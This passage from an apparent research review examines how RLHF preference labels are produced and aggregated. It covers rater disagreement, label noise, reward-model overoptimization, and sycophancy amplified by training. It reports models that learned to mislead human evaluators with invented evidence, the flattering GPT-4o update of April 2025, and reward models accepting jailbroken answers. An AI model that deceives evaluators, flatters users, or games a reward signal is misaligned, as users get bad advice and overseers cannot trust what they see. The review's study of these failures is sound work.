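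Zhang and colleagues tried to do this by reading pairs that had divided the raters. They counted a pair as diverging if raters chose different winners, leaving out pairs where everyone had chosen a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater on each side considered their choice significantly better.

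They sorted the causes into ten categories. The shares add up to more than 100% because a pair could have several causes.

| What divided the raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| An underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
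| Errors, including made-up facts | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Raters prefer longer answers on average, but they often disagree about how much text they want.

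Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual tastes and perspectives rather than mistakes, which would mean that a developer who takes a majority vote throws away information about people. The table gives this some support, since errors account for a minority of the splits in both datasets. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the coders only identified a difference between two answers that could reasonably divide people. Almost any two answers differ in length, so coders could find such a difference even in a pair on which every rater agreed, or in one where a rater simply guessed. A better test would have coders look for causes both in pairs that divided the raters and in pairs that didn't, without knowing which were which.

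The coding required judgment. When three of the researchers coded 50 more pairs from each dataset, the kappas between them were 0.59 and 0.58. With samples of 50 to 100 pairs, a share of 20% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Raters can also disagree because they guess differently about what someone else wants, even if they don't want different things themselves. Most of these prompts came from real users whom the raters didn't know. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model introduced itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt. The user probably had one of these in mind. Raters who disagreed over the pair were guessing which one, not expressing rival values that a fair system should represent. Raters also had to guess how much expertise an answer should assume. Search assessors likewise disagreed when they imagined different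 people behind the same short query.

The case for preserving disagreement is strongest when raters judge how well answers meet their own needs, or when the question is about values, such as what a model should refuse. If the aim is to measure how useful an answer is to the person who asked, much of this disagreement is error that comes from having someone else rate it.

### Consistent answers to a different question

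None of the ten categories covers a rater who understood the word "helpful" differently. Such a rater is hard to spot because their work doesn't look careless.

Suppose raters compare three replies to the speaker who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation. The first explains what adrenaline does to the body, the second says that the panic is normal and will pass, and the third gives a timetable for the evening. A rater who reads "helpful" as "informative" picks the first, one who reads it as "comforting" picks the second, and one who reads it as "actionable" picks the third. Each rater might make the same choice a month later, but at most one of them would be measuring what the developer meant by "helpful".

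Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in everyone who answers it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating a question can't detect a failure of invariance, because each person interprets the question the same way every time. They recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, or using a technique from exam design called differential item functioning. An exam board checking whether a question is unfair compares students from two groups who have the same overall ability. If one group still does worse on that question, the question is probably measuring something besides that ability. A developer could similarly take groups of raters who agree about pairs with a clear winner and look for the kinds of pair on which the groups systematically disagree.

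How a developer should respond to disagreement depends on its cause. If raters want different things, the developer might build a model that adapts to each of them. If they only interpret the rating form differently, personalization would preserve the misunderstanding, and the developer should instead replace "helpful" with narrower questions. Narrower questions won't fully solve the problem, because raters who dislike an answer tend to mark it down on everything.

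### Opinions that people don't have

All of this assumes that each rater has a preference. Survey researchers have doubted that about their respondents since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several political issues, people's earlier answers barely predicted their later answers to the same questions. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are known as non-attitudes. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers.

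Psychologists have found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They react differently to the same treatment when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate. They may also choose A over B when asked to pick one, but give B the higher score when asked to rate both. Preference labels may therefore depend on how they were collected, since some developers ask raters to choose and others build pairs from scores.

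Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to RLHF. They sort labels into four types and recommend a different treatment for each:

- A *non-attitude* has no preference behind it. The developer should drop it or give it less weight.
- A *constructed preference* is a judgment made on the spot, which might have come out differently if the rater had noticed something else. It contains some information, and the remedy is to ask more carefully.
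- A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the process, such as a rater who didn't read the answer. The developer should fix the task or screen the raters.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's values or tastes, though it may still be unsettled. It is suitable for training.

To tell them apart, the paper proposes checking whether a rater makes the same choice when an item is repeated, when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't, and when the two responses swap sides. It also proposes checking whether the rater takes similar positions on different items that involve the same value. Low consistency on exact repeats suggests a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference.

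Few datasets have the same person rate the same answer more than once, but Ghafouri and colleagues found some accidental repeats in PRISM, where people scored models' answers on a 100-point scale. One person typed "Hello" on three occasions, received the same reply each time ("Hi there! How can I help you today?"), and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

They found 44 cases in which the same person scored the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One constructed preference involved a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the person scored 87 and 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on the reader's mood. One artifact involved a reply that merely repeated the user's words but still scored 47 one time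 and 1 the other.

### Testing the evidence

The "Hello" scores are hard to explain as a considered view of greetings. But the researchers acknowledge that the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because they selected the cases for being inconsistent. The 57% figure is the share of non-attitudes among exact repeats that had already failed the check, not among ordinary labels.

The classification also depended on the researchers' judgment. If they couldn't think of a preference someone might plausibly hold about the content, they leaned towards calling the case a non-attitude. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in that category. The researchers treat this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but their coding rules made it very likely. They also matched the prompt, the answer and the model, but did not list the rest of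 the conversation as something they matched. Someone who scores "You're welcome!" may be scoring the advice that came before it, and a greeting may look worse when shown beside a livelier one.

A more serious problem with the broader figures is that they include cases where people gave different scores to different answers, as raters are supposed to do. PRISM examined 683 pairs of scores, each pair from the same person after nearly identical prompts, and found that 136 pairs (20%) differed by at least 15 points. The prompts were exactly the same in 135 of those 136 pairs, but the answers were also the same in only 65. In the other 70, the answers were different.

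The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. Both figures could be right if a few very consistent people supplied most of the pairs, but the appendix makes this unlikely. It mentions an earlier finding that only about 27% of PRISM raters had any inconsistency, and if that were true of the same 683 pairs, the median rater's rate would be zero. The 56% is consistent with a much larger pool in the same appendix, where 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. The researchers matched those pairs by prompt alone. Because PRISM had people score several models' answers to the same prompt, most of that 55% may well be people noticing that some answers were better than others.

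The second dataset, PluriHarms, raises a similar difficulty. In it, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers took seven pairs of similar prompts and found that a person's scores for the two prompts differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (36%). But they had already decided that four of the seven pairs deserved different scores, for example because one prompt asked for more graphic cruelty. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, people correctly gave the worse prompt a clearly higher score in about 106 of the 240 cases.

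A smaller but more convincing result comes from the three pairs, out of seven, that made the same request in different words. For these pairs, a person's two scores were more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. The rate varied by subject, from 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs to 22% and 24% for the two technical pairs, which few raters would have been equipped to judge. The scores for the two reactor prompts also differed by 15 points on average, so part of the effect was a shared reaction to the wording rather than individual confusion.

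### Who gets filtered out

The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The verdicts come from PluriHarms, so they concern the harmfulness of requests and not a choice between answers. They also rest on a different meaning of "inconsistent", which has nothing to do with repeats:

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within one harm theme / variance expected if the same rater's prompts were grouped at random.

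If Ana gives 80 to every prompt about privacy and 20 to every prompt about money, her scores don't vary within either theme, so her inconsistency ratio is 0. Ben judges each prompt on its merits, and gives 5 to a question about where a chief executive studied and 95 to a request for a child's personal details. Both prompts are about privacy, so his ratio will be around 1 or higher, and he counts as the less reliable rater even though he might be paying more attention.

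Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters with a below-median ratio gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the rest. They interpret this as a sign that unstable raters are biased towards permissiveness, but it could equally mean that people who judge prompts individually find more of them harmless.

To measure the effect on verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with using all the raters, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the other half changed it on 11. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. Dropping half the raters is also a much bigger step than removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", as the paper's discussion puts it. And since one half was 13 points stricter, some borderline prompts were bound to cross the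 threshold, as they would have if the raters had been split by strictness alone.

The experiment shows that choosing whose labels to keep can change what counts as harmful, but not that the verdicts improved. The paper leaves open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Is an unstable choice still a preference?

A defender of current practice can accept that people waver but argue that it doesn't matter. In random-utility theory, which economists use to model choices, the value a person puts on each option fluctuates from moment to moment. Someone who picks the warm reply 75% of the time has a weak preference for it. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this variation and would score the warm reply about 1.1 points higher than the other.

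Such a person would often fail a consistency check, because they would make the same choice on two occasions only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But discarding their labels would lose information. The theory can also describe a rater with no preference, as someone who picks each answer half the time. Collecting such a rater's labels is wasteful, but with enough of them the errors cancel.

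Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to see constructed preferences, and that training on them can be defensible. But they reply that the theory doesn't distinguish wavering between good reasons from having no preference, or from variation that depends on something irrelevant, such as the wording of a question or which answer appeared first.

The point about irrelevant influences is the stronger of the two. Errors cancel only if people without a view choose at random, and there is little reason to expect that. A tired rater who can't tell which reply is better may always pick the longer one, which would look like a firm preference. Repeating the comparison a week later wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same reply would still be longer. Swapping the replies' positions would catch a rater who always clicks on the left, but not one who goes by length.

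Repeats are therefore useful mainly for finding raters who answer haphazardly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. Developers should be careful about acting on the results, though, because someone who guesses on 20 repeated pairs will still match their earlier choice on 14 or more of them about 6% of the time, and someone with many weak but real preferences could easily match on fewer. An "unsure" button would address the problem more directly, as long as raters don't lose pay for using it.

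### Tired and distressed raters

A rater's judgment may also depend on how their day is going. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who label under sustained strain come to prefer replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally and delay advice. A rater who has spent the afternoon reading messages about self-harm might choose the warm reply to the panicking speaker, even if they would have chosen the blunt one that morning.

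If a fraction *f* of labels comes from people in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the warm reply by δ, the overall chance rises by *f* × δ. If a fifth of labels are affected and the effect is 15 percentage points, a warm reply that would have won 50% of the time wins 53%, and collecting more labels wouldn't remove the extra three points.

Shared working conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it seems. If raters work in groups of *n* and their labels have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

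These numbers are illustrations, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say. Nobody has measured *f*, δ or ρ for preference raters. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, who do related work, often for the same kinds of contractor. It makes it plausible that raters are sometimes distressed, but doesn't show that distress changes which answer they choose.

HelpSteer3 offers weak evidence that conditions shared by a group of raters can affect their labels. Raters from one contractor, Scale AI, mostly called the winning answer "better", while those from another, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the contractors may have trained their raters differently. However, Translated's raters handled the multilingual prompts, which may have been easier for the models, making the answers closer in quality. The difference is also in how strongly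 raters stated their preferences, so it doesn't show whether the two groups would have picked different winners.

Only companies with records of each rater's work can test the proposal properly, because they would need to know what a rater had read before each choice and separate the effect of that reading from the effect of changes in the prompts. The repeated pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend would make this easier. A company could show raters the same pair early and late in a shift, randomly vary whether they saw distressing material in between, and count how often they switched to the warmer reply.

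## What does a reward model learn from raters who disagree or judge different things?

A developer rarely knows why two raters chose different answers. The usual training method pools everyone's labels and fits one score to each answer, without modeling the reasons for disagreement.

Suppose 100 people compare the warm and blunt replies to the speaker who is panicking about a presentation, and 70 choose the warm one. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these votes differ by

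ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.

The reward gap is 0.85 whether each of the 100 people would pick the warm reply seven times out of ten, or 70 of them always want warmth and the other 30 always want bluntness. In the second case, a chatbot that always gives the warm reply will let down the same 30 people every time.

A score gap of 0.85 at least shows that the vote was closer than 95 to 5, which would give a gap of 2.94. Real reward models often lose even this information. Zhang and colleagues found that the models they tested gave about the same score gaps to pairs that divided the raters as to pairs on which raters largely agreed. Training on majority votes could cause this, because 3 to 2 and 5 to 0 produce the same label, but the result also held for models trained on every rater's label. A more likely reason is that a reward model has to estimate the gap for a new pair from the text alone. If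 long answers usually win, a long answer gets a high score even on a question where half the raters would want a short one. Training a language model on these scores then pushes it towards one answer just as strongly when raters are divided as when they agree.

### Random errors and shared leanings

Some disagreement is plain error, such as a click on the wrong side. Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer one answer, and random mistakes reverse a fifth of all labels. The answer's share of the vote becomes

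0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

and the score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. In general, if *p* is the true share and ε the fraction of labels reversed,

recorded share = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(*p* − 0.5).

If mistakes reverse the same share of labels in every comparison, every vote moves towards 50% by the same proportion. As long as that share is below half, no vote crosses 50%, so the better answer still wins. But with a fifth of labels reversed, each lead shrinks to 60% of its true size, and a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²) to detect a narrow one.

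A bias that raters share can reverse which answer the reward model scores higher. Suppose 60% of careful raters would prefer the blunt answer to the Lisbon traveller with the 25 kg suitcase, which gives the correct limit, over the breezy one. If 30% of the raters instead skip the fact-checking and always choose the breezy answer, the blunt answer's share falls to 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and its score goes from 0.41 above the breezy answer's to 0.32 below it. This changes 18% of the labels, whereas random mistakes in 20% of them would have left the blunt answer ahead with 56%. Collecting more labels from the same kind of raters would make the 42% estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

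### How much noise does harm?

Researchers have tested random label errors by corrupting labels on purpose, and reward models tolerate a good deal of this corruption. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that flipping labels at random changed the models' confidence but barely affected their accuracy, which counts only whether the right answer gets the higher score.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured both effects on Anthropic's data. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Halving the average score gap required swapping 16% of the labels for one model and 33% for a larger one. This is close to what the arithmetic predicts, since random flips should halve the gap at a rate of 19% for a pair where 90% of raters prefer the same response, and 25% for a nearly even pair. The paper treats this insensitivity to swapped labels as a danger because a quality check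 based on accuracy would miss the corruption. A uniformly smaller gap is fairly harmless, though, because a developer can compensate by lowering the penalty for drifting from the original model.

More worryingly, the reward model in the same experiment still tended to score longer answers higher when half the labels were swapped, which left no information in them about which answer raters preferred. The correlation between an answer's score and its length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 after the swap.

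*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) is consistent with this, even though its reward model still scored 0.757 on the benchmark RewardBench with "50% corruption", compared with 0.804 at 25%. The paper replaced labels with random ones, about half of which would have been correct anyway, so 50% corruption reversed only about a quarter of the labels. With every label random, the score fell to 0.532, close to guessing.

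Noise does more damage in training on problems with checkable answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise, and measurable losses when 20–30% of the data was noisy. At 50% noise, improved versions of the standard training algorithm still did 3.1% to 7.3% worse than the basic version did on clean data. One likely reason is that a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the model attempts the problem, whereas a reward model averages a mistaken label with thousands of others about similar texts. The paper also measured the performance of the finished language model, which is a stricter test than measuring a reward model's accuracy.

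All these experiments spread the errors evenly, but real errors are probably uneven. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data are noisy, and argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more noise. If random mistakes had reversed 39% of the labels evenly across the data, no model could predict more than 61% of them. Reward models predict over 70% of the choices in the helpfulness part. So the errors must be concentrated in certain pairs, or many of the labels counted as noisy must follow a pattern that a model can learn.

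*CleanRM* (2026) gives the example of raters who value emotional validation and may therefore choose a different reply from the one that reflects the "true preference". Calling their labels noise assumes that somebody knows the true preference.

Methods that correct for random errors in preference labels can fail when the errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared randomly flipped labels with labels flipped according to answer length, which made shorter answers seem better. When the length-dependent flips reached 20%, a method that models label noise did worse than uncorrected direct preference optimization. The performance of the paper's own method declined more gradually.

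Cleaning the data has a similar weakness, because it can treat real disagreement as error. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the fifth of pairs with the weakest estimated preference harmed its reward model, and that reversing suspect labels improved results on the validation set. Reversing a label corrects it if the rater made a mistake, but if the label came from a minority who consistently want something different, the developer has replaced their preference with the majority's.

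### A contest decided by average wins

When raters do want different things, the training method has to combine their wishes somehow. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule it uses. They call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". It could be the rater's identity, the instructions they followed or a fact they happened to know. They proved that with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory:

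Borda count of A = the probability that a rater prefers A to another answer, averaged over all the answers.

A's comparison with itself counts as one half. Training raises an answer's score while the answer wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it while the answer wins less often. The scores stop changing when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher score always implies a higher predicted number of wins, so the final scores rank the answers by their actual number of wins.

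This order can differ from the order of average usefulness, as an example using numbers from the proof shows. Ten travellers ask whether a 25 kg suitcase is allowed, without naming an airline. Answer A gives the exact limit and fee for an airline that six of them are using. Answer B explains how to look up the limit, which helps nine of them somewhat. Answer C suggests leaving a coat at home, which helps everyone a little.

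| | Usefulness to six travellers | To three others | To the last one | Average usefulness | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Answer B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Answer C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Each traveller votes for whichever answer is more useful to them. A beats both B and C by six votes to four, and it is also the most useful on average. But B beats C by nine votes to one, which gives B the highest Borda count. If C's score is set to 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.17 for B and 1.03 for A. The reward model therefore predicts that B will beat A 54% of the time, although A wins 60% of the time. Without C in the data, A would have scored higher than B.

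*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a well-known defect of Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. The survey also notes that the analogy with elections is limited, because elections have a fixed list of candidates while a language model can write endlessly many answers. The theorem also requires unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random from all the answers, and a score for each answer that can vary freely. Most datasets have only a few answers to each prompt, so the theorem is better read as describing a tendency.

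A reward model trained on raters who disagree tends to give little weight to strong needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most vote against answers that mention the Pell Grant, which is money for low-income students, because they don't need it. Missing that information hurts the few who need it far more than seeing it annoys the rest, but each vote counts the same. Borda count can still be safer than maximizing average intensity, which would favour whoever felt most extremely.

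Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can, in general, recover average usefulness from preference votes alone. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. Answer B might be worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the others, for an average of 1, or 1 to half and −3 to the others, for an average of −1. The votes split evenly in both cases, so a method that uses only votes can't tell whether B is better or worse than A on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that a reward model's scores do rank answers by average usefulness when people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, provided that distribution isn't too oddly shaped.

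Hidden context also arises when a dataset combines labels collected under two sets of instructions. HH-RLHF contains labels for helpfulness and labels for harmlessness, but the reward model's input doesn't indicate which kind a label is. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on each part and on both together. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot.

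| Labels used for training | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Predicted raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scores answers on a mix of helpfulness and harm, which neither group of raters was asked to judge. It accepts a quarter of the jailbroken answers, because a harmful answer can score high enough on helpfulness to outweigh its harm. A developer can fix this particular mixture by training a separate model on each kind of label, because Anthropic kept the two kinds apart. When raters follow the same form but interpret "helpful" differently, there is no record of which interpretation each label reflects.

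### What optimization adds

A biased score does limited damage if people only use it to compare things that already exist, as in Voorhees's study, where the search systems had finished their work before anyone judged it. Training a language model on a biased score can do more damage, because each update makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly by mistake.

Let an answer's score be *r* = *u* + *s*, where *u* is its usefulness and *s* is its appeal, meaning everything else that wins votes. Measure all three from their averages, and suppose they follow a joint bell curve. The usefulness to expect from an answer with score *r* is then

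expected *u* = *r* × Cov(*u*, *r*) / Var(*r*).

The variance, Var, is the square of the spread. The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Since *r* contains *u*, Cov(*u*, *r*) equals Var(*u*) + Cov(*u*, *s*).

If usefulness and appeal are independent and both have a spread of 1, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1), so half of every gain in score is usefulness. If appeal instead has a spread of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with usefulness, the covariance of *u* and *s* is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2, so Cov(*u*, *r*) is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The variance of the score is 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6, so the fraction is −0.2/2.6, or about −0.08, and usefulness falls slightly as the score rises.

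The simplest way to optimize is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*n*. The table gives the average result of picking the best of 100.

| Appeal compared with usefulness | Usefulness gained per point of score | Pairs where the higher score goes to the more useful answer | Usefulness of the best of 100 | Appeal of the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
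| Same spread, independent | 0.50 | 75% | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Twice the spread, independent | 0.20 | 65% | +1.1 | +4.5 |
| Twice the spread, correlation −0.6 | −0.08 | 46% | −0.3 | +4.4 |

These spreads and correlations are only illustrations. When appeal is independent of usefulness, optimization still makes answers more useful, though some of the effort is wasted on appeal. Optimization does harm only when appeal varies more than usefulness and also conflicts with it. That is plausible when the useful answer is bad news, as it was for the traveller, and much less plausible when someone asks for a recipe.

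Sometimes the conflict appears only at the extremes. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may well be more useful, so a reward model learns to favour length. Optimizing against that reward model then produces answers longer than any the raters saw, and the extra text stops being useful.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this kind of failure at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs with it and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized answers against a smaller model and scored those answers with the gold model.

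The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For best-of-*n* the gold score followed

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of how far the answers have drifted from the original language model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the drift penalty). The score peaks at *d* = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels postponed the decline. The usual penalty on drift, on the other hand, worked only like stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score for a given amount of drift, though this may depend on the training settings.

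Every label in this experiment was correct because the gold model defined correctness, so the decline came entirely from the smaller models' failure to copy the gold model on unusual answers. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out a second source of error in real labels, which is that raters may choose answers that only appear to match what people want. This second error matters most if raters can't judge usefulness, because a reward model that copied them perfectly would still have it.

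The decline also occurs in methods that skip the reward model and train on preferences directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that a similar formula fitted these methods. Correcting for length didn't remove the problem.

More recent work asks how much optimization a given number of labels can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the achievable gain grows roughly as

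√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted drift. If *K* is much smaller than log *M*, the developer is wasting labels. If it is much larger, the developer risks optimizing the reward model's mistakes. Doubling the labels raises log *M* by only 0.69, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises its square root by about 40%.

They tested the dependence on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller learners, and the formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gains. It fitted nearly as well when random noise had changed 33.6% of the labels. This again suggests that random errors do little harm, this time judging by the selected answers instead of the reward model's accuracy. But the noisy labels still came from the gold model's scores, so the test didn't include a group of raters who shared a leaning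 towards something else. The formula also implies that a developer would gain little from just buying more labels of the same kind.

### Amplifying agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied a leaning that raters do seem to share. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. They showed that the covariance argument applies to any property of an answer. For a small amount of optimization,

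change in how common the property is ≈ strength of optimization × Cov(property, score).

For example, suppose a model goes along with a false belief in 30% of its answers, and those answers score 0.5 higher than the ones that correct the user. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, so optimization of strength 1 should raise the rate to about 40%. The exact formula gives 41%, and at strength 4 it gives 76%. A modest preference in the labels can therefore make agreement the model's usual behaviour. If the model had agreed in only 1% of its answers, strength 1 would raise the rate to only 1.6%, because there would be so few agreeing answers to reinforce.

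Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models have this leaning, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had another language model freely write several candidate answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

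Optimization therefore made answers more truthful on most of these prompts, which fits the earlier finding that truthful replies tend to win preference labels. A developer who looked only at the average could still miss that answers were getting worse on a large minority of prompts. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is greater when the person who wrote the prompt labels the replies, because someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer a reply that agrees with it. They haven't tested this, but it would be a drawback of letting users judge answers to their own questions, which is otherwise sensible.

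### Did training teach models to mislead people?

The studies discussed so far used reward models as judges, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people evaluate answers from before and after training. The researchers, who knew the right answers, gave thirty-five evaluators three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, and gave ten students ten minutes to check a program.

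| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose after training but correctness barely changed, so better answers explain almost none of the increase. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers than before. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

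The study became a standard illustration of how training on human approval affects a model, but its training set-up had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut the passages so short that the language model lacked the information to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it had little basis for rewarding correct answers, and the language model had little chance of learning to give them. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

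Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, but with a newer language model and full rather than shortened passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, it did little better than guessing, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passages. One of Wen's team replied that judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full passages either, but Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help. Because their computing time was limited, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

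The people in the original study did accept more wrong answers, but the study no longer supports the claim that ordinary training on preferences has this effect. Together, the two experiments suggest that training against a reward model that couldn't see the facts made answers more persuasive, while training against one that could see them made answers more accurate, even though both reward models had learned from the same kind of votes. A preference rater who doesn't look up the traveller's weight limit is also judging without the facts, like the reward model that didn't have the passage.

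### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes that this and other changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

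Most users vote before they can know how the advice turned out, but OpenAI still considers the votes useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Problems arose when OpenAI gave the votes more influence over training. It changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and has published no experiment that isolates the effect of the votes, so how much they contributed remains uncertain.

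OpenAI's checks before release failed. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI went ahead based on their reaction. Such trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had just begun to maximize thumbs-up ratings, so the update was likely to do well in the trial whether or not it helped users.

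## Can labels be collected that measure usefulness?

After OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, it changed what it said it wanted to measure. According to OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it is improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That sign is weak, because the Lisbon traveller who paid $100 at the airport may well open ChatGPT again next week to ask about something else.

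A label can measure usefulness only if the person giving it knows what resulted from the answer or has enough information to predict it. Developers have tried several ways to give labelers this information.

### Rating after the outcome

The most direct way is to wait for the outcome and then ask for a hindsight rating. But a developer can't send thousands of people to the airport with overweight suitcases to collect such ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated the consequences instead. Their argument rests on the difference between two estimates of how well things will turn out for the user:

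- The *foresight value* is what the user expects, given what they believe after the conversation.
- The *hindsight value* is what a separate model of the world predicts will follow from the user's decision, without relying on what the chatbot told them.

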